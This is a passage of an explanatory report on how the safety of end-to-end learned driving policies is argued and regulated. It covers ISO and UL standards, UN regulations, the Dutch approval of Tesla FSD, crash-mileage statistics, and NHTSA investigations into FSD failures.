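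ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a policy might not stop for a wheelchair user because the training data contained very few. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from those they find, and show that any conditions they haven't found are rare enough. To do this, they need a description of what the car is supposed to do. Imitation learning uses recordings of human driving in place of that description, and some of the recordings show drivers failing to give way. Someone therefore has to write down the intended behaviour separately and check the recordings against it.

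ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, set requirements for the training and test data, argue that the component meets them, and monitor it after release. For a pedestrian detector, a data requirement can be precise, such as a minimum number of wheelchair users at night, all correctly labelled. But in behaviour cloning, the label is whatever the driver did, so nobody can call it incorrect without first deciding what the driver should have done. And if one network does all the driving, the requirements for the component are nearly the same as those for the vehicle, so deriving one from the other achieves little.

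Among safety standards, the American UL 4600 deals most directly with safety cases. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover the assistance systems that most customers use. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning. Developers must also choose measurements that would show after release if an assumption in the case was wrong. UL 4600 doesn't set a passing score or require a particular road test. An end-to-end policy can therefore meet the standard, but how much that shows about its safety depends on how rigorously the assessor examines the safety case.

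### Covering the operational design domain

Since the developer of an end-to-end policy has to test the whole car, the safety case depends heavily on which situations the tests include. Suppose engineers list six kinds of pedestrian, five ways of stepping out, four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six approach speeds and four kinds of obstruction. That gives 14,400 combinations for one type of crossing, which they can run in a simulator but not on a test track. But the list contains only factors the engineers thought of, so it could miss a misleading cue such as the traffic cones at roadworks.

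Passing every test scenario supports only a modest safety claim. If a car passes 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from realistic conditions, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A robotaxi that meets pedestrians at 20 crossings a day reaches 1,000 such crossings in 50 days, so the test can't rule out that each car fails to give way about once every seven weeks. A developer who wants to make a stronger claim needs far more runs, or evidence about how the policy makes its decisions.

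### Readable outputs and explanations

*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) includes interpretable cost maps among the ways to make end-to-end planners less opaque. A cost map scores each part of the road by how undesirable it is to drive there, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest total. The map is better evidence of why a car brakes than a box drawn around a detected pedestrian, because the planner uses the map to choose the path. The box shows only that the pedestrian was detected. Engineers can check whether the cost is high wherever a pedestrian stands, but they can't see why the network set that cost, so they can't infer from the scenes they checked what it will do in others.

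Some policies also explain their plans in a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian". Alpamayo-R1's explanations sometimes contradicted its plans, and even an explanation that matches the plan may not give the real reason for it. The car may be slowing because the vehicle in front braked, while the explanation mentions the pedestrian because recorded explanations usually mentioned one.

To test whether a learned driver's explanation reflects why it braked, engineers have to change the scene or the explanation and see whether the car behaves differently. They can remove the pedestrian from a simulated scene and leave the braking vehicle. If the car slows as before, the pedestrian was not needed to explain its braking. They can also replace the network's written explanation with "the crossing is clear" before it generates the path. If the path stays the same, the explanation had no influence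 on it. If the car drives on, the explanation affects the decision, so a wrong explanation can cause a collision. An explanation that passes these tests is useful to crash investigators, who otherwise have little information about why the car acted as it did, but it is weak evidence that the car will stop at the next crossing.

### When a camera fails

Readable outputs may be more useful as warnings. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examined UniAD and ST-P3, two end-to-end networks that produce readable outputs on the way to a plan, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor light, distorted images and failed sensors. Its Total Risk measure combined how soon an incident would happen, how close the car came to it and how hard the impact would be. A separate predictor learned to estimate from the network's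 readable outputs how much a condition raised this risk above its normal level.

When a camera failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that weren't there. The same fault could therefore make one car drive through an occupied crossing and another brake on a clear road. A monitor designed for one network might miss the problem in the other, since an empty object list is normal on an empty road. A safety case needs separate sensor-failure tests for each network.

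Outputs from the networks' early stages gave the best warning signals. Predictors trained on severe conditions also worked in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. A developer who tests a monitor only in light rain therefore has no good reason to trust it in a storm. Two research networks are too few to show that either result holds for commercial systems.

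### Why retraining can undo earlier evidence

Evidence about a policy applies only to the version that produced it. In a modular system, engineers can replace the planner and keep the test results for perception, as long as the camera images and the perception software stay the same. Retraining an end-to-end network can change any of its weights, and so its response to any scene. Training SimLingo on its own mistakes doubled its long-route score but made it worse in scenes with harmless changes.

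A policy's average failure rate can improve after retraining even if the policy now fails in situations it used to handle. Suppose the old version fails at 100 of 10,000 simulated crossings, and retraining fixes 60 of these failures but causes 40 new ones. The total falls to 80, yet the car now hits or cuts off pedestrians in 40 situations that it used to handle safely. A regression test therefore repeats the old scenarios with the new version and compares the results one by one. A developer can refuse to release a version that fails seriously in a scenario the previous one passed. Some of the scenarios should be kept secret from the engineers and changed from time to time, to prevent tuning to the test.

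Nebot and Berrio Perez describe another check, in which a new version plans for situations from the fleet without controlling the cars, and a program scores the plans for safety and comfort. This open-loop test can reveal a plan to drive through a crossing where the human stopped. They also describe distillation, in which developers train a second network, which will run in the car, to copy the one they improved. The copy may behave differently from the original, so it needs its own tests.

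Developers can then release the new version to a small part of the fleet first. If it has a dangerous fault that appears once every 100,000 kilometres, 1,000 cars driving 40 kilometres a day will encounter it about every two and a half days. A million cars would encounter it 400 times on the first day. But if the fault appears once every 100 million kilometres, the small group would need nearly seven years to encounter it. Waymo similarly expands its service area in stages when its results meet set thresholds, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Staged release limits the damage from common faults, but other road users still take part in the test without having agreed to it.

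In places that approve cars before sale, retraining may also require renewing the approval. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to work out which approved systems a software update affects, and to involve the approval authority if the update changes something the approval covers. For an end-to-end policy, it is hard to argue that retraining leaves braking for pedestrians unaffected.

### UN Regulation 171 and the Dutch approval

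Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reports that UN members adopted rules for such systems in February 2024, to take effect that September. A carmaker has to show that the system keeps the driver attentive, document the system's design and safety analysis, pass track and road tests, and report on how it operates after sale.

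Tesla's system didn't fully fit the existing rules. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, points out that the system doesn't require the driver to be physically involved at all times, whereas the rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways. The system can also adapt its speed to other traffic. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, an exemption for new technology. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) explains that the system must then offer an equivalent level of safety.

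The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's FSD Supervised provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that the evidence included more than 4,500 track scenarios, 13,000 rides with customers, and documents on over 400 requirements. In its later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW said it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas without it. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

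This is much more independent than relying on a company's own word. But the comparison would make the system look safer than it is if the people supervising the test cars were more attentive than ordinary customers, and outsiders can't find out whether they were. RDW published its conclusions and the amount of testing, but not the results. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

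RDW's safety claim applies to the driver and the policy together, not to the policy alone. In its approval statement, RDW called the system "safer than" other driver assistance, and in June it called the system "at least as safe". Both times it gave strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. RDW said that correct use of the system benefits road safety, but ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable incorrect use.

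The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, wrote to RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions seemed to go beyond even the planned extension of Regulation 171. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which a Swedish official was surprised that the car could exceed the speed limit and a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving at 80 kilometres per hour on icy roads. A Danish official, however, was impressed by how the car handled rush hour in Copenhagen.

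Tesla has since changed the European version. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a cut in how far the car may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55 km/h. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop from 75 km/h, compared with 24 metres from 55 km/h and 21 metres from the limit. Jakobi adds that drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and get earlier warnings to pay attention. These changes are useful and easy for an authority to check because they are written rules, but they are not evidence about what the network learned.

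As of early December 2026, the EU has not decided whether to approve Tesla's assisted driving system. Twelve member states recognise the Dutch approval, but according to Jakobi, the European Commission has written that everyone involved still thinks the system needs further technical changes. The responsible committee meets on 15 December and may vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population (ecomento, *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem*, 2026). France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

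In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that the committee meets in private. Commercial secrecy may justify hiding Tesla's software, but it is a weak reason for withholding how often the car failed RDW's tests, because RDW could publish those counts without revealing how the network works.

### The UN regulation on driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems, which drive without a supervising person. The rules cover cars such as Waymo's but not driver assistance systems. The forum adopted them as Regulation 185 under the UN's 1958 agreement, and also under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China.

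Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly a month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation. If that date is right, no authority can yet approve a car under the regulation.

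The regulation comes close to making UL 4600's approach law. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. They also need simulation, track and road tests, a safety case, a data recorder in the car and monitoring after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative said when presenting the draft that it relied more on these processes than on strict pass-fail tests.

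Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, describes the rules as technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). An end-to-end policy can therefore qualify, but the manufacturer has to argue that it is safe without the module requirements in the crossing example. Whether the evidence is enough depends on guidance that the working party was still drafting in 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows.

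Under the 1958 agreement, once one member approves a car, the others accept it without further checks, so the weakest assessor could matter a great deal. The 1998 agreement has no such rule. The public can read the regulation, but the manufacturer presents its safety case to the authority, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that anyone else will see it.

### Britain and the United States

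Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving cars that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". A company that wants authorisation must show that its car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and must take legal responsibility for how it drives. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a crime. That gives the company a strong reason to disclose test failures to the regulator, though the Act doesn't oblige it to publish its safety case. The public gets a register of authorised vehicles and government reports on how they perform. Under a timetable set in 2025, the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

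In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator checks them once they are on the road. The federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives, so Tesla could sell its system there without an approval like RDW's. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. RDW warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable, so a good safety record in one region is weak evidence that the system is safe in the other.

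Americans can learn more about a driving system after it crashes than before it is sold, because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve driving automation. But companies can ask to keep parts of these reports secret. Popa writes that in its reports on two fatal crashes, Tesla blacked out the account of what happened, the software version and the area where the system was meant to operate. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla has since retrained the policy that was running.

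## What driving on public roads can show

Crash records from public roads don't depend on assumptions about how simulated pedestrians or drivers behave. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before their absence is meaningful evidence of safety.

### How many miles without a fatal crash

Suppose a car's fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of R per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−Rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, a developer needs enough miles that a fleet with rate R would have had only a 1 − C chance of driving them all without a fatal crash. Setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C gives

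n = −ln(1 − C) / R

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below this, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the rate. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the federal estimate for 2024, it must drive 250 million. Both figures are slightly too low, because some crashes kill several people and so there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths.

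A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would take about four and a half years to cover 250 million miles. One fatal crash during that driving would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles.

A small improvement on human drivers takes much longer to prove. If the cars really had 20% fewer fatal crashes, they would need to drive about 4.5 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement at 95% confidence. Over that distance, they would have about 43 fatal crashes, compared with 54 for human drivers.

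Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. Even if nobody had died, that distance would only rule out rates above about 150 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 125 times the national rate. Human drivers would average about 120 deaths over the 10 billion miles driven with FSD, so that distance is more than enough for a comparison, but a human supervised those miles.

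### Why adding up miles can mislead

Suppose one version of a policy drives 200 million miles without a fatal crash. The company retrains it, and the new version drives another 50 million, also without a fatal crash. The company can count all 250 million miles as evidence for the new version only if retraining did not make the policy more dangerous. On their own, the new version's 50 million miles rule out only rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. Regression tests in a simulator can support the claim that the new version is no worse, but the argument then depends partly on the simulator.

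Miles on different roads aren't interchangeable. If a robotaxi company drives 240 million miles in a dry, spacious suburb and 10 million in an old city centre with heavy rain, its average crash rate mostly reflects the suburb. The policy could be far more dangerous in the city centre without changing that average much.

Supervision affects the crash record most. If drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes that a policy would cause, the policy would crash 100 times as often without them. To estimate the crash rate without supervision, a company would have to simulate what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had done nothing.

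### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about them sooner. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel to human rates based on police crash reports from the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's rate was 85% lower for crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% lower for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

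The researchers work for Waymo, but their study was peer reviewed, and the company publishes crash and mileage data that outsiders can use to check the comparison. Because the cars had no supervising driver to prevent their mistakes, the study is much stronger evidence about driverless operation than any record of supervised driving.

At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so the study can't show much about deaths. The human average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, which makes it an easier standard than Britain's "careful and competent" driver. The results also reflect Waymo's whole system, not just its trained network.

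### Tesla's figures and the Reuters review

Tesla claims a similarly large advantage for supervised driving. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, published on 15 June 2026, describes what the company sent regulators, based on letters and emails that Reuters obtained through public records requests.

In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, a link to its own safety report and wrote that more use of FSD makes roads safer. Soon after RDW approved the system in April 2026, a Tesla policy manager asked the Swedish authorities for similar approval. His slides included the claim that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

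Reuters had examined these statistics a month earlier and found that Tesla was comparing different kinds of crash. For its own cars, the company counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but the US rate it used for comparison included much milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the estimate of lives saved was highly misleading. It assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including freight lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

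Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. RDW said it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests, but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. An investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency said Sweden would look at all the evidence. The correspondence shows that Tesla gave regulators misleading figures, but not that those figures decided the Dutch approval.

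Tesla's figures may have had more influence in Greece. A Greek regulator, explaining the country's plan to approve FSD, cited American data showing a large drop in accidents, though the transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla. In Norway, Tesla drivers sent the company's statistics to the road authority. Stein-Helge Mundal of the authority replied that they were "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident statistics.

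Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, then wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that they asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A few ordinary mismatches in a comparison can make FSD look seven times safer even if it has no effect on safety. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

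Suppose one in three crashes by human drivers sets off an airbag. If Tesla counts only its airbag crashes and compares them with all crashes by human drivers, a fleet with an average crash rate appears three times safer.

Now suppose that drivers have one crash per million miles on city streets and 0.4 on motorways, with or without FSD. If 80% of FSD miles but only 40% of other miles are on motorways, the FSD fleet averages 0.52 crashes per million miles and other drivers average 0.76. The FSD fleet then appears to go about 1.5 times as far between crashes because more of its miles are on motorways. If newer cars also go 1.6 times as far between crashes as the average car, the three effects together make FSD look about seven times safer.

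Driver intervention affects the comparison. People may switch FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, which adds difficult miles to the manual total. A driver may also take control two seconds before an impact that the policy made unavoidable. If the company counts only crashes with FSD on at impact, it counts this one as a crash under human driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, includes every relevant crash in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than 400 metres in that time.

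A fair comparison would therefore use cars of the same age on the same roads, count the same types of crashes for both groups, and apply one rule for late takeovers. RDW reviewed a comparison with recent Teslas, which accounts for vehicle age, but the result still depends on where the test cars drove.

Tesla could avoid much of the matching by running an experiment with the free trials of FSD that some customers get. It would choose at random which owners received a trial, then count every serious crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. The difference between the groups would show the effect of offering the system. Tesla would also need to let outsiders check the count. Dudley Curtis of ETSC, the road-safety group that criticised the Dutch approval, told Reuters that Tesla should have a qualified university researcher verify its data.

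### Two federal investigations of FSD

NHTSA has two investigations into how FSD drives under supervision. Its documents provide more detail about individual failures than Tesla's statistics do.

| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Vehicles covered | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
| Crashes | 9 | 14, among 58 incidents |
| People hurt | 1 killed, 1 injured | none killed, 23 injured |
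| Latest known stage, December 2026 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation |

#### Glare, fog and dust

After four reported crashes, NHTSA opened the visibility inquiry to find out whether FSD responds properly when sun glare, fog or airborne dust affects its cameras. The inquiry initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, moving an inquiry to an engineering analysis means that NHTSA has found enough evidence to suggest a significant safety problem. The analysis may lead to a recall or end without a finding of a defect.

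Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency doubts that this software works. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers to the agency, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

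The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA moved the inquiry to the next stage, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

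Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting over part of the period. Anyone checking Tesla's published crash rates would first need to know how complete the count is, though the rates could still be accurate, since airbag crashes may be easier to identify.

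In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which outsiders would need to turn crash counts into rates. It also asked for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

#### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two common kinds of incident. In the first, the car drives into a junction against a red light. NHTSA had six reports of such crashes, four of them with injuries. In at least some of these crashes, the car had come to a complete stop before entering the junction. In the second, the car enters a lane for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line.

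Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA concluded that the problem there might be repeatable, and it understands that Tesla has since acted to fix it. A repeatable failure is good evidence of a fault in the system, because a driver's momentary lapse would be unlikely to recur at one junction. But a fix for one junction may not help at others, and NHTSA doesn't say in its account whether Tesla changed a map, added a rule or retrained the network.

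By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla's records may contain many more incidents. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that its staff had to check 8,313 records by hand after a keyword search, though many were unrelated to traffic violations. NHTSA extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the review among Tesla's regulatory problems in October.

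Neither investigation has produced a crash rate. Drivers choose whether to complain, so 62 complaints could be most of the incidents or a tiny share. The investigations can establish that a type of failure exists and whether drivers had time to respond, but the crash counts don't show whether FSD fails more often than human drivers do.

### Two stops in live lanes

Popa, drawing on reports by the news site Electrek, describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in moving traffic. On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of the I-4 motorway in Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup truck ran into the back of it, and its driver died too.

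Tesla reported to the regulator that both cars had a driver assistance system engaged and a speed of zero. That rules out a car moving slowly in traffic but leaves most other explanations open. The policy might have planned the stop because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or a guard might have raised a false alarm. Many assistance systems also stop the car on purpose when the driver no longer responds to warnings. These causes would need different remedies, and Tesla blacked out the parts of the reports that might distinguish them.

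In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths with similarly redacted federal records. The headline names both systems because either might have been on. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, so a crash with it engaged may provide no evidence about the end-to-end network.

### What a crash can reveal about imitation learning

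A record that a system was engaged during a crash doesn't establish that the system caused it. In Texas, a Model 3 drove into a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

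To separate the possible causes, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash in the traffic-violation inquiry, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. If a car ran a red light, the logs could distinguish the following cases:

| Possible cause | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Perception misread the light | The system recorded a green light |
| The planner ignored the light | It recorded red but planned a path through the junction |
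| A guard or controller failed | The plan stopped at the line, but the car's commands did not |
| The driver caused it | The accelerator pedal was down |

A driver who had time to stop the car and did nothing may also share responsibility in the first three cases.

Even a log that fits the second case would not show that imitation caused the mistake. The network might have copied drivers who set off just before the light turned green, or learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as cars in the next lane starting to move. Alternatively, Tesla's reward training might have given progress too much weight.

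To test whether imitation was responsible, engineers would need to find the training recordings that resemble the crash, retrain the network without the suspect ones, and run both versions through the same scene. Only Tesla could do this, because it has not published its recordings or the details of its training. NHTSA has asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train two visibility detectors, but those detectors are trained separately from the driving policy. The public may not see Tesla's answers. Land Line reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's public page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

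Tesla began giving customers a version of FSD with an end-to-end driving network in early 2024, so the fatal crash of November 2023 almost certainly involved older software with more hand-written driving code. The crash is evidence about cameras in poor visibility and about late warnings, but it provides little evidence about policies trained by imitation.

A robotaxi's error has fewer possible causes because no driver supervises the car. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation. If the allegations are true, the automated system is at fault, but the cause could still be an outdated map, a missed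 sign or a habit copied from human drivers.

### Whether drivers can catch the mistakes

Supervision works only if the driver notices a mistake and has time to correct it. If a car waiting at a red light sets off at 2 metres per second squared, with crossing traffic 8 metres ahead, a driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 metres of where it started. A driver who takes three seconds to react is already in the path of the traffic.

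Drivers need to respond even earlier on a motorway in poor visibility. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop, so she must be warned of a stationary vehicle at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it.

Drivers can become worse at supervising a policy as it improves. If a policy makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 1,000 of them, the car crashes once every million miles. If the next version makes a tenth as many mistakes but the driver misses ten times as large a share, the crash rate stays the same. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the new version would see only about one dangerous mistake a year, so they would have little reason to expect the next one.

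*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides experimental evidence for this effect. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a bag in the road, and the automated car did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. People may be less cautious on a test track than on a real road, but they also had only half an hour to build up trust in the car, compared with months in daily use.

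NHTSA raises the same concern about FSD. In its July letter, the agency says that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they had to intervene. The agency asked why Tesla changed a degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also listed 15 public statements and videos, including one showing a driver making espresso with FSD engaged, and asked whether they implied more automation than the system provides.

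These documents don't measure how attentive FSD drivers are. A carmaker could measure it by recording how long drivers take to respond to FSD's real mistakes, and whether that time grows as mistakes become rarer. Cameras that check where a driver is looking can detect someone who is texting, but they would have rated the 21 drivers in the experiment as attentive.
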